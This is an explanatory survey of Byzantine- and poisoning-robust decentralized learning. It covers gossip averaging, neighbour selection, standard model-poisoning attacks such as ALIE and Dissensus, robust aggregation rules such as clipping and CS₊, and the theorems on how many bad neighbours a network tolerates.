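# Robustness of decentralized learning to Byzantine and poisoned peers when nodes choose their own neighbours

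## How peers train a model together, and how a bad peer can interfere

Decentralized learning trains a machine-learning model on many machines without a central server. Each machine, or node, trains its own copy of the model on its own data, exchanges copies with other nodes and averages the ones it receives, so the raw data never leaves its node. Federated learning, the better-known alternative, also keeps the data on separate nodes but sends every update through a server, which becomes a single point of failure and, in a large network, a bottleneck.

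Without a server, no central party checks what a node sends. An honest node follows the protocol and trains on uncorrupted data. A node is poisoned if it follows the protocol but its training data is corrupted. Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may send anything, including different messages to different recipients, and may collude with other such nodes. The name comes from a 1982 problem by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, must agree by messenger whether to attack a city. As *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) recounts, no method works in that problem unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

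A node's neighbours in a round are the nodes whose models it receives and uses. In some systems the node helps choose them. It can use this choice to keep bad peers out, but an attacker who learns how the node chooses can try to get chosen.

### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on some data, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which moving the parameters raises the loss fastest. Training means moving the parameters in small steps in the opposite direction.

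Write xᵢ for the model of node i at the start of a round. The node first takes a local step:

yᵢ = xᵢ − η gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of the node's own data, η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step length, and yᵢ is the resulting half-finished model. The node then exchanges half-finished models with its neighbours and averages them:

xᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ

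The sum runs over node i itself and its neighbours. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to the model from node j, and xᵢ⁺ is the model node i starts the next round with. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) requires that the weights at each honest node are non-negative and add up to one, and that two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. If every node is honest and the network is connected, repeated averaging of this kind, called gossip, brings all nodes to the average of their starting values.

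Methods differ in how nodes average models and take gradient steps. In *Epidemic Learning*, an algorithm described below, a node gives equal weight to its own model and each model it received. In the GRANITE framework, also described below, a node averages before taking its gradient step. In work by He and colleagues, each node steps along a running average of its past gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. Momentum smooths out random differences between honest models, which can otherwise disguise several of the attacks described below.

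The honest nodes want a model with a low average loss over their data. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) excludes Byzantine nodes from that average because nobody can verify the data an attacker claims to have.

### Four ways to get neighbours

The oldest arrangement is a given graph, whose links are set by a person or by physical limits before training starts and don't change. He and colleagues consider cases such as sensor networks, where a device can only reach others a short distance away. A node on a given graph cannot replace a bad neighbour and can only give that neighbour's model less weight.

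If every node can reach every other, each node can pick new neighbours at random every round. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) used this method to speed up training in a setting without attackers. In a network of 96 nodes learning to classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, picking new neighbours each round gave 65.3% accuracy after 3,000 rounds, compared with 63.4% for a fixed random graph and 61.8% for an unlucky fixed graph whose two halves were joined by only two links.

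To choose neighbours at random, a node needs a list of participants, and in a large open network no node has a full one. A peer-sampling protocol instead gives each node a view, a short list of peers that it currently knows and may contact, and keeps refreshing it. *GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which a node picks a random peer from its view and the two swap part of their lists. Among honest nodes, the views come to resemble uniform random samples of the whole network. But each node learns about possible neighbours from messages sent by other nodes, some of which may be Byzantine.

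Finally, a node can choose which of the models it receives to use. The standard example is an algorithm by Guo and colleagues, first named Mozi and later UBAR. As He and colleagues describe it, the node first keeps the models closest to its own. Of these, it then keeps only those whose loss on a random sample of its own data is no higher than its own model's. If none passes, the node uses the single model with the lowest loss. This comes close to robust aggregation (combining received models so that a limited number of bad ones has limited effect), since discarding a model in effect drops a neighbour for that round. The method is weak under heterogeneity (differences between honest nodes' data), because a model from an honest node with unusual data can also be far from the node's own model and have a high loss on its data.

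### Pull, push and who chooses whom

In a pull, node i chooses a peer j and asks for its model. In a push, the sender chooses which node receives its model, so a node does not choose whose models arrive. The averaging step is the same in both cases.

de Vos and colleagues used push. They analysed two versions. EL-Oracle arranges the links so that each node sends to s others and receives from the same s, but the nodes have to coordinate to achieve this, and in the experiments a central coordinator did it for them. In EL-Local each node picks its s recipients alone. Everyone still sends s models, but the number that arrives varies from node to node, and the nodes that send to i are in general different from the nodes to which i sends. The imbalance is mild when everyone is honest. In a simulation with 10,000 nodes and s = 13, nodes received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds.

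A Byzantine node need not stop at s recipients. Suppose 1,000 of those 10,000 nodes are Byzantine and each pushes its model to everybody. An honest node then receives about 12 honest models and 1,000 bad ones. If nodes pull instead, the same honest node draws 13 models, of which 1.3 on average are bad. El Mrini and colleagues chose pull for this reason. De Vos and colleagues suggest capping the number of models a node processes per round to even out the load, but a cap would not help here because Byzantine nodes could send early and fill it.

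Pulling limits the attacker only if the receiver draws from an undistorted list of peers. Belal and colleagues let each node pull from the peers in its view, so they must also defend those views.

### What the attacker can do

Two studies can both claim robustness to 20% Byzantine nodes and mean different things, because they grant the attacker different powers.

The attacker may corrupt data, models or peer discovery. If it corrupts only a node's training data, for instance by swapping the labels, the node still sends the result of a real training step. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the parameters itself, so it can send anything that data corruption could produce and much else. An attack on peer discovery changes which peers a node hears from without altering the models. The attacker either floods honest nodes' views with Byzantine identifiers or surrounds one node so that it hears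 from no honest peer (an eclipse attack). Belal and colleagues point out that earlier work on robust aggregation assumed the attacker would not interfere with peer discovery. Threat models usually place some limits on the attacker. In He and colleagues' model, a Byzantine node cannot change an honest node's memory or tamper with messages between two honest nodes.

El Mrini and colleagues let the attacker hold any number of nodes below half of the network. On a given graph, however, the total is a poor measure of the harm they can do, because one Byzantine node with heavily weighted links to everyone can do great harm, while a large group with a few light links to honest nodes can do almost none. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) instead measure the combined weight of the Byzantine neighbours around each honest node, as He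 and colleagues do. Results therefore also depend on whether the Byzantine nodes are placed at random or where the attacker chooses.

Any such count assumes that the attacker cannot freely add nodes. In a Sybil attack, one machine creates many identities and can gain a majority, which takes only 101 extra identities in a network of 100 nodes. He and colleagues treat Sybil attacks as a separate problem, and note that truly decentralized remedies sometimes rely on complex mechanisms such as blockchains or proof that each identity belongs to a distinct person. Belal and colleagues also exclude these attacks. A guarantee for "up to 30% Byzantine nodes" therefore applies only to networks where something else already limits identities.

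Most proofs assume that the attacker sees everything. In El Mrini and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the honest nodes' updates, which nodes each of them drew in the current round, and how they combine models. Real attackers will usually know less, and a guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also holds against them. The assumption gives less assurance in an experiment, which tests only the attacks that somebody programmed.

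The ability to send different messages to different peers matters more in decentralized learning than in federated learning. In federated learning, a server takes one update from each participant and sends the same result back to all. Without a server, a Byzantine node can send each neighbour a different update, tailored to that neighbour's model, and the neighbours may have no link over which to compare what they received.

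Attackers have different goals. Belal and colleagues study untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants training to fail for everybody. Another attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model do what the attacker wants on inputs that carry some trigger and work normally on all others. An attacker may also target a single victim. The usual measures do not detect all of these attacks equally well. El Mrini and colleagues call an algorithm resilient if every honest node ends with a model at which the gradient of the average honest loss is small. This definition covers attacks on a single victim because it applies to every honest node, but a backdoored model could still satisfy it because honest data contains no triggers. An average score over all honest nodes can also hide a single victim, since one ruined model among 300 lowers the average by at most a third of a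 percentage point.

### The standard attacks

Sign flipping is the crudest attack in common use. The attacker takes an honest update, multiplies it by −1, often scales it up, and sends the result to push the average towards higher loss.

The A Little Is Enough (ALIE) attack exploits the variation among honest models. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values and send μ − zσ, where z is small. Each value could plausibly have come from an honest node, but all the attackers shift the values in the same direction every round, so the error builds up.

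In the Fall of Empires attack, also called inner product manipulation, the attacker sends −ε times the average of the honest gradients. When ε is small, the message is close enough to the honest gradients for some defences to accept it, although it points in the opposite direction to their average. Since nodes in decentralized learning exchange models rather than gradients, Belal and colleagues adapted the attack. Their attacker sends the victim its own model plus a multiple of the negated honest average, and tunes the multiple by search.

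He and colleagues designed Dissensus for networks without a server. The attacker works out where the honest neighbours of node i would pull it and sends a model that pulls the other way:

xⱼ = xᵢ − εᵢ · Σₖ Wᵢₖ (xₖ − xᵢ) / Σₘ Wᵢₘ

The sum over k covers the honest neighbours of i, the sum over m covers its Byzantine neighbours, and εᵢ sets the attack's strength. In a model with one parameter, suppose node i holds 10, its two honest neighbours hold 12 and 14, it has one Byzantine neighbour, and all four weights are one quarter. At strength 1 the attacker sends 4. The average of 10, 12, 14 and 4 is 10, so node i stays where it was, as if it had not communicated. In general, as He and colleagues prove, an attack at strength 1 leaves the node's value unchanged. They also prove that the distortions at different nodes cancel out in a fully connected network, so the attack works only because nodes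 receive models from just part of the network.

### The standard rules for combining models

A node can defend against these attacks by replacing the weighted average with a robust rule. Suppose it has n models to combine, and at most b of them are bad.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle one of the n values. It needs n to be at least 2b + 1.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It removes the b largest and the b smallest values and averages the rest, and it too needs at least 2b + 1 models.
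- Krum keeps one whole model and discards the others. For each model it measures the distance to the n − b − 2 models nearest to it, and it keeps the model for which this distance is smallest. It needs at least 2b + 3 models.
- Nearest-neighbour mixing is a preparatory step. It replaces each received model with the average of the n − b models closest to it, itself included, which draws the honest models together before another rule combines them. El Mrini and colleagues follow it with a trimmed mean.
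- Clipping keeps every neighbour but limits how far each can pull. If a neighbour's model lies further from the node's own than a threshold τ, the node shortens the difference to length τ and then averages as usual. In He and colleagues' notation, xᵢ⁺ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + CLIP(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)), where CLIP(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z and ‖z‖ is the length of z.

These rules reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues compared several of them in 2019, using a server and 20 nodes learning CIFAR-10. Without attackers, every screening rule they tried was less accurate than plain averaging, and the median and Krum lost the most. With four Byzantine nodes, plain averaging collapsed, while the robust rules lost accuracy to varying degrees but kept working. In *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues attribute the loss without attackers to lower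 statistical efficiency, since a median needs more participants than a mean to reach the same precision.

The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate of b to run, but the median does not, and neither does clipping once someone has set the threshold. How well any of these methods protects a node depends on how many of its own neighbours are bad, which the node cannot observe.

### An example with one number

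Suppose again that the model is a single number. A node has five neighbours and, for simplicity, averages only their values, not its own. Four are honest and send 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2. The fifth is Byzantine and sends 100, which raises the mean from 2.0 to 21.6. The attacker can also choose the mean. The honest values add up to 8, so to make the mean 50 it sends 5 × 50 − 8 = 242. Yang and colleagues give the same method for gradients.

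The median of the five values is 2.1. If the attacker had sent −100, the median would have been 1.9. Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 1.9 and 2.1.

Now let more of the five neighbours be bad, each sending 100:

| Bad neighbours | Values received | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 100 | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 100, 100 | 41.2 | 2.1 |
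| 3 | 1.8, 1.9, 100, 100, 100 | 60.7 | 100 |

With three bad neighbours, the middle value is a bad one, so the attacker controls the median as completely as it controlled the mean. The trimmed mean doesn't help either, since for b = 3 it would need seven values. Vlaski and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority in every honest node's neighbourhood. Clipping slows the damage. If the node holds 2.0, gives equal weight to itself and its five neighbours, and clips at 0.2, the three bad neighbours can together move it by at most 0.1 in a round. But they can push again in the next round, and the two honest neighbours, under the same clip, cannot fully pull it back. Establishing how many bad neighbours a node can withstand on a given network, and with which rule, requires a proof.

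A node can draw mostly Byzantine neighbours even when few nodes in the network are Byzantine. If 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and every honest node draws five neighbours at random each round, a particular honest node has about a 0.7% chance of drawing three or more Byzantine ones. However, this happens to at least one of the 90 honest nodes in roughly 46% of rounds. If an attacker fills half of the list from which a node draws, that node's chance rises to about 50% in every round, even though the network still has only 10 Byzantine nodes.

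## Proofs for a fixed network: how many bad neighbours it can tolerate

Control engineers studied a simpler problem before machine learning researchers took it up. Each node holds one number, and the honest nodes must converge on a common value even though some of their neighbours misbehave. The usual method is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. In the version described in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), each honest node moves to a weighted trimmed mean that discards the F highest and F lowest values, where F is the maximum number of misbehaving neighbours any honest node may have.

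W-MSR can fail even when every node has many links. For example, a network could have two groups of 20 honest nodes, with every node linked to its whole group and to F nodes in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each node at 0 receives F ones, discards them as the largest values and stays at 0. The nodes at 1 discard the zeros in the same way, so the groups never agree. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) also gives an example in which W-MSR fails on a well-connected network without any malicious nodes.

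*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) restates a sufficient condition from earlier work. A set of nodes is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the set. A graph is r-robust if, of any two non-empty sets with no node in common, at least one is r-reachable. According to the survey, W-MSR succeeds on every (2F+1)-robust network, and for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which it fails. To be sure of withstanding one bad neighbour per node, a network should therefore be 3-robust. An exact condition exists for a weaker attacker, which *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) calls a malicious node. It breaks the protocol but still sends the same value to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) reports that with at most F such nodes in the whole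 network, W-MSR succeeds exactly when the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust. This stricter property also depends on how many nodes have enough neighbours outside their set.

These conditions are hard to use for learning. Checking r-robustness directly from its definition means going through about 1.7 billion pairs of sets for a network of only 20 nodes. W-MSR also guarantees only a value between the lowest and highest honest starting values, whereas learning needs something close to the average. Even that guarantee requires more nodes as the number of parameters grows. Gaucher and colleagues cite a result that, in d dimensions, f Byzantine nodes can prevent agreement inside the range of the honest models unless the network has at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes. For a model with a million parameters and a single Byzantine node, that is 1,000,003 nodes. Proofs for learning therefore require only that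 the honest models get closer, on average, to their common mean.

### ClippedGossip and the radius it needs

In the analysis by He and colleagues, two numbers describe the network. The first is δ, the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node. The second is γ, the spectral gap of the honest subgraph, which consists of the honest nodes and the links among them. If the honest nodes gossiped alone, each round would cut their distance from their average by at least the fraction γ. The gap is 0 if the honest subgraph is disconnected.

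Their method, ClippedGossip, applies the clipping rule described above, with a threshold, or radius, τᵢ for each node. Let D be the root-mean-square distance of the honest models from their average. He and colleagues prove that, with a suitable radius, one round leaves the honest models at a distance of at most

(1 − γ + c√δ) · D

from the old average, where c is a constant. The round is sure to help only if γ is larger than c√δ. In training, the error that remains is at most of the order of δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures heterogeneity as the spread of the honest nodes' gradients.

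They also prove that every method needs good connectivity. For example, two large groups of equal size, A and B, might have all possible links inside each group but only one link between them. A Byzantine node has one link to each group. All nodes in A hold 0. In the first case, B also holds 0 and the Byzantine node pretends to belong to another group that holds 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the Byzantine node pretends to belong to a group that holds 0. The nodes in A can't distinguish the two cases, because in both they have one link to a group with zeros and one to a group with ones. But the true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so A must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only two links, however large the groups are.

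The proof for ClippedGossip leaves a practical gap, because the radius depends on information that nodes don't have. A small radius cuts off honest neighbours and a large one lets attackers in. Let b be the total weight of node i's Byzantine neighbours, and let A be the sum, over its honest neighbours, of weight times squared distance from node i. In Gaucher and colleagues' version of the calculation, clipping the honest models causes an error of at most A/τ, and the attackers add at most bτ. The total is smallest at

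τ = √(A/b),

which is the radius that He and colleagues use. To compute A, node i must know which of its neighbours are honest, and a node that knew this could simply ignore the others.

A node can't solve this problem by including every neighbour in the sum. In the earlier example, the node holds 2.0, its honest neighbours hold 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, and a Byzantine neighbour holds 100. With unit weights, A is 0.1 and the right radius is about 0.32. If the node counts the Byzantine neighbour as honest, the radius rises to 98 and clipping does nothing. Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut argue in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) that the method is very sensitive to the clipping radius and that nobody knows what happens when it is too large. The experiments by He and colleagues used a radius that nodes can compute, but no theorem covers it. Some attacks that break ClippedGossip are described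 below.

### Adding up differences robustly

Gaucher and colleagues closed this gap in 2025 with a general framework and a clipping rule that does not require nodes to know who is honest. In their framework a node does not combine the models it receives. It combines the differences between its own model and each of theirs:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η F((wᵢⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ) for all neighbours j)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, F is the aggregation rule, and η is now the step size for communication, not the learning rate. If F is the plain weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip. The differences between two honest nodes are equal and opposite, so in ordinary gossip their changes cancel and the average stays the same. The changes don't cancel this way under a robust average of the neighbours' models, which on a sparse network gives a biased estimate of the overall mean when honest nodes have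 different data.

F should come close to the weighted sum over the honest neighbours without knowing who they are. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b, ρ)-robust summation if, for any vectors zⱼ with weights ωⱼ, and for any set S that leaves out a total weight of at most b,

‖F − Σ ωⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ ωⱼ‖zⱼ‖²,

where both sums run over S. In the update, S stands for the honest neighbours. The right-hand side contains only honest vectors, so the attacker cannot raise the permitted error by sending something extreme. If all honest neighbours already agree with node i, F has to return zero whatever the attackers send. A clipping threshold fixed in advance fails this test, because attackers could still pull the node by up to the threshold. The constant ρ measures the quality of the rule, and smaller is better.

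The proofs describe the network by the algebraic connectivity of the honest subgraph, written μ₂. This is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the subgraph's Laplacian, a matrix with the total weight of each node's links on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ off the diagonal for each link. Whatever values the honest nodes hold, the weighted sum of squared differences across their links is at least μ₂ times the sum of their squared distances from the average. A network that is easy to split has a small μ₂, because its two halves can hold very different values while few links join nodes whose values differ.

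The main theorem supposes that no honest node has Byzantine neighbours of total weight more than b, that 2ρb ≤ μ₂, and that η is at most 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian. One round then multiplies the honest models' mean squared distance from their old average by at most

1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb).

At 2ρb = μ₂ this factor is 1, so the theorem guarantees progress only if the inequality is strict. In the proof, Gaucher and colleagues treat each round as ordinary gossip plus an error. The definition bounds the error at each node by the disagreement across its honest links. Summing these bounds over all nodes counts every honest link twice, once from each end, which gives the 2 in 2ρb.

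Repeated rounds bring the honest nodes to full agreement, but the value they agree on can drift from their original average. Write δ for 2ρb/μ₂. The squared drift is at most 4δ/(γ(1 − δ)²) times the original variance, where γ is here the ratio μ₂/μ_max. Suppose 100 honest nodes all have links to one another, ten Byzantine nodes have links to everyone, and ρ is 2. One round leaves at most 40% of the mean squared distance, but the bound on the squared drift is 4.4 times the original variance. With two Byzantine nodes, it is about 0.38 times. Near the limit, the theorem therefore allows honest nodes to agree on a model that is a worse estimate of their average than the models they started with. In training, several communication rounds between gradient steps still help, because the part of the error due to heterogeneity then shrinks with δ.

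### No algorithm can promise more

Gaucher and colleagues also prove a converse. For any b, any μ_min ≤ 2b, any h and any algorithm, there is a network on which the algorithm is not guaranteed to bring the honest models any closer to their average. In this network, the honest subgraph has algebraic connectivity of at least μ_min, and each honest node has Byzantine neighbours with a total weight of at most b and honest neighbours with a total weight of more than h.

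The network has three groups of m nodes. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to k nodes in each of the other two groups. One whole group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. With unit weights, each honest node has k Byzantine neighbours and the honest subgraph has μ₂ = 2k, which puts the network exactly at the limit.

Suppose group 1 holds the value x, group 2 claims to hold x, and group 3 claims to hold y. If group 3 is Byzantine, the honest nodes already agree, so a reliable algorithm must leave group 1 at x. Group 1 would receive the same messages if group 2 were Byzantine instead, so it must stay at x in that case too. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold x and y respectively, while the Byzantine nodes in group 3 tell group 1 that they hold x and tell group 2 that they hold y. Neither group moves, so the honest nodes make no progress towards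 agreement. The argument holds for any group size m, so the limit does not depend on how many honest neighbours a node has.

The converse shows that a guarantee based only on b and μ₂ cannot extend to 2b ≥ μ₂, because there is at least one network at that threshold on which every algorithm fails. It does not show that all networks with 2b ≥ μ₂ fail. Gaucher and colleagues note that a proof using another property of the graph might allow more Byzantine neighbours on particular networks.

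### A threshold that nodes can compute

The theorem and the converse meet at ρ = 1. Gaucher and colleagues reach that value with an ideal clipping threshold, but like He and colleagues' radius it requires knowing who is honest. In 2025 they left open whether a practical rule can do as well. Their practical rule, CS₊, has ρ = 2. With unit weights it works as follows:

1. The node sorts its differences from its neighbours by length.
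2. It sets the threshold τ to the length of the 2b-th longest difference.
3. It shortens every longer difference to τ and adds up all of them.

In general, the threshold τ is the largest value for which differences of length τ or more have a total weight of at least 2b. In the example with the Byzantine neighbour at 100, the lengths are 98, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. For b = 1, τ is the second-longest length, 0.2. With η = 0.2, the node moves from 2.0 to 2.04, compared with 21.6 under plain gossip.

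The choice of 2b explains the value of ρ. The clipped neighbours have a total weight of 2b, of which at most b is Byzantine, so the honest neighbours among them have a total weight between b and 2b. Attackers can contribute at most bτ to the error. After clipping, these honest neighbours still have a total weighted length of at least bτ, so the total error is no larger than their weighted length before clipping. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a bound of 2b times the sum in the definition. If the honest weight among the clipped neighbours were exactly b, the same step would give ρ = 1.

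| Rule | Must know who is honest | ρ | Condition for progress | Byzantine share in a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal clipping threshold | yes | 1 | 2b < μ₂ | below 1/3 |
| CS₊ | no | 2 | 4b < μ₂ | below 1/5 |
| Geometric trimming | no | 4 | 8b < μ₂ | below 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal radius | yes | 4 | 8b < μ₂ | below 1/9 |

Geometric trimming discards the b longest differences and adds up the rest. The last column gives the arithmetic for a complete network, where every node has a link to every other. In that case μ₂ equals the number of honest nodes and b the number of Byzantine ones, so the condition 2b < μ₂ requires more than two-thirds of the nodes to be honest, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

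Earlier guarantees were much weaker on large networks. Gaucher and colleagues give the condition for a 2023 method by Wu, Chen and Ling as 8b√H ≤ μ₂, where H is the number of honest nodes. In a complete network with 100 honest nodes, this condition allows one Byzantine node, while the one for CS₊ allows 24.

CS₊ still needs b as an input, and it assumes that every neighbour sends its messages. If nodes wait for every message, a Byzantine node can halt them by staying silent, so Gaucher and colleagues let each node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. Their proof then requires twice the connectivity, which for CS₊ means 8b < μ₂. The weights are less of a problem. Under the Metropolis–Hastings scheme, two neighbours tell each other how many links they have and set the weight of their shared link to 1/(m + 1), where m is the larger number. A Byzantine node that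 lies about its links can therefore get a weight of at most 1/(d + 1) at an honest node with d links.

### How many bad neighbours some networks allow

The following limits are arithmetic from the theorem, with unit weights, so that b counts neighbours.

| Honest subgraph | μ₂ | Most bad neighbours per node, ρ = 1 | With CS₊, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, complete | 100 | 49 | 24 |
| Two groups of 13, 8 links per node across | 16 | 7 | 3 |
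| Large random graph, 20 links per node | about 11.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ring of 8 nodes | about 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

For the random graph, μ₂ is close to 20 − 2√19, a standard approximation for graphs in which every node has 20 links. Five bad neighbours beside 20 honest ones make up a fifth of the neighbourhood, and the two that CS₊ allows make up an eleventh. So an honest majority of neighbours, which was enough to keep the median in range in one round, is far from enough to guarantee progress across a sparse network.

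The ring has μ₂ = 2 − 2cos(2π/8) ≈ 0.59. If even one node has one bad neighbour, 2b equals 2, which is more than three times the limit. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for the ring, although the converse, as worded, does not prove that every algorithm fails there.

### The Spectral Heterogeneity attack and the experiments

The same analysis led Gaucher and colleagues to a new attack, Spectral Heterogeneity. The Dissensus attack increases the disagreement among honest nodes in the next round, but gossip smooths out some patterns of disagreement faster than others. The slowest pattern to fade is usually given by the Fiedler vector, the eigenvector for μ₂. It assigns a number to each node, and the signs of these numbers typically split the network into its two most weakly connected parts. In Spectral Heterogeneity, the Byzantine nodes measure how far the honest models already differ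 along this pattern and push each node further in its own direction. On the network of two groups, if one group averages 1 and the other −1, the attackers pull the first group up and the second down. They need to know the honest subgraph and all honest models.

The experiments tested CS₊, geometric trimming, ClippedGossip with its practical radius, and Wu and colleagues' method against Spectral Heterogeneity, Dissensus, ALIE and Fall of Empires, with attack strength tuned separately for each method. The main test trained the two groups of 13 honest nodes from the table above to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST over 300 rounds, with one to eleven Byzantine neighbours per node. On this network, the proof for CS₊ covers up to three Byzantine neighbours per node, and the converse result applies from eight upwards. Spectral Heterogeneity damaged the other three methods more than Dissensus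 and ALIE did, but CS₊ resisted it well. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that the theory correctly predicts the order in which the methods break down.

The comparison also covered random graphs of 20 honest nodes with varying connectivity, and CIFAR-10 with 16 honest nodes over 5,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a change in training loss did not always affect test accuracy, particularly under Spectral Heterogeneity and Dissensus. Each training configuration ran with one random seed, so small differences between methods mean little. The tests of plain averaging, without any learning, used six seeds.

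### Removing the furthest neighbours before clipping

A year before CS₊, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) fixed the clipping radius in another way. Each node replaces the neighbours' models furthest from its own with its own model, as long as the total weight removed stays within δ. It then clips the remaining models using He and colleagues' formula, but sums over the remaining neighbours instead of the honest ones. The node can therefore compute the radius from the models it has received and an estimate of δ.

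Remove-then-Clip has a looser error bound than ClippedGossip with the ideal radius. For ClippedGossip, the squared error at a node is at most 4δ times the weighted sum of squared distances to the honest neighbours. For Remove-then-Clip, it is at most 10δ times the largest of those squared distances, so a single honest neighbour with unusual data can weaken the guarantee. The proof also requires δ to be at most of the order of γ². When the proof applies, the final training error is again of the order of δζ²/γ².

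Yang and Ghaderi tested the rule on a random network of 30 nodes, where each pair was linked with probability one half. They sorted the MNIST digits by label before dividing them among the nodes, so the nodes held very different data. With five Byzantine nodes and a six-layer neural network, Remove-then-Clip was more accurate than ClippedGossip by 10% under inner product manipulation, 5% under ALIE and 13% under Dissensus. With ten Byzantine nodes, the gains for the same attacks were 26%, 4% and 35%. The Byzantine nodes' links were random, so the results do not cover an attacker who picks its position. Gaucher and colleagues did not include the rule in their comparison.

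For nodes that don't know δ, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small value and raising it if training fails or accuracy is too low. An attacker could defeat this by behaving well until the nodes have settled on a value.

### Links that come and go

All of these proofs take the links as given. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2020) allows the links to change from round to round. Its method adds a penalty to the loss for disagreement between neighbours. In each round, a neighbour pulls each parameter up or down by a fixed amount, and the value it sent affects only the direction. A Byzantine neighbour that sends 100 to a node at 2.0 therefore has the same effect as one that sends 2.1. A larger penalty increases the fixed amount, which draws honest models closer together but also lets attackers shift them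 further.

Peng and colleagues allow the honest subgraph to be disconnected in any given round, but they require the average network to be connected. This network contains every honest link that recurs with positive frequency in the long run, whether at random or on a schedule. They prove that the honest models then reach a neighbourhood of the best solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the number of Byzantine nodes and on the network. The result covers strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, so it does not apply to neural networks.

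It also assumes that the links are independent of the data samples that nodes draw during training. A node that picks neighbours by looking at their models breaks this assumption, because the models depend on those samples. Gaucher and colleagues' one-round bound is more useful here because it holds for any starting values, so it can be applied afresh in each round to whatever links exist, even if the nodes chose them by comparing models. But the bound guarantees progress only in rounds where the condition on μ₂ holds, and it does not allow a temporary split.

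### What a node gains and loses by dropping a neighbour

For CS₊, a network's margin of safety is μ₂ − 4b. If every node drops one bad neighbour, b falls by one and the margin grows by 4. If nodes drop honest neighbours instead, μ₂ stays the same or falls by an amount that depends on the network, as calculations with the examples above show.

On the random graph with 20 honest neighbours per node, three bad neighbours per node are too many for the guarantee, which requires μ₂ > 4b, because 4b is 12 and μ₂ is about 11.3. If a filter removes one bad neighbour from every node, the requirement drops to μ₂ > 8. A random graph with 16 honest neighbours per node still meets it, with μ₂ at about 8.3, so the network gains the guarantee even if the filter also removes up to four honest neighbours from each node.

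The two groups of 13 tolerate fewer lost links, and with four bad neighbours per node the margin is exactly zero. If every node drops one link to the other group, μ₂ falls by 2, so removing one bad neighbour per node offsets the loss of at most one such link. Any filter that prefers similar models will tend to drop exactly these links if the two groups have different data. Once it has cut all eight of each node's links to the other group, μ₂ is zero and the honest groups can no longer learn from each other. Meanwhile, the filter would keep a Byzantine node that sends something similar to its neighbour's own model. On the ring, losing one honest link reduces μ₂ from 0.59 to 0.15, and losing a second splits the ring.

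A node can also keep a doubtful neighbour but give it less weight. On the ring, a Byzantine neighbour with a weight of 0.1 makes 4b equal to 0.4, which is within the limit. Honest nodes must reduce weights or drop links mutually, because the proofs assume that honest neighbours give each other equal weight. The proofs do not cover a node that stops listening to a peer that still listens to it, which can easily happen when nodes pull.

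No node can check the margin directly, because μ₂ belongs to the honest subgraph and depends on where the Byzantine nodes are. Suppose a network has two groups of 20 nodes, each fully connected internally but with no links between the groups, plus nine hubs linked to every node. Two of the 49 nodes are Byzantine. If both are ordinary group members, μ₂ is 9 and 4b is 8, so CS₊ has its guarantee. If both are hubs, b is still 2 but μ₂ falls to 7, and CS₊ loses its guarantee. A designer who knows the whole network can allow for the worst case, since removing k nodes from a graph with unit weights lowers its algebraic connectivity by at most k. The full network here has an algebraic connectivity of 9, so removing two nodes leaves at least 7, the value reached when both Byzantine nodes are hubs. Gaucher and colleagues left open which nodes an attacker should corrupt to do the most damage on a given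 network, and the studies of attacker placement described below address this question.

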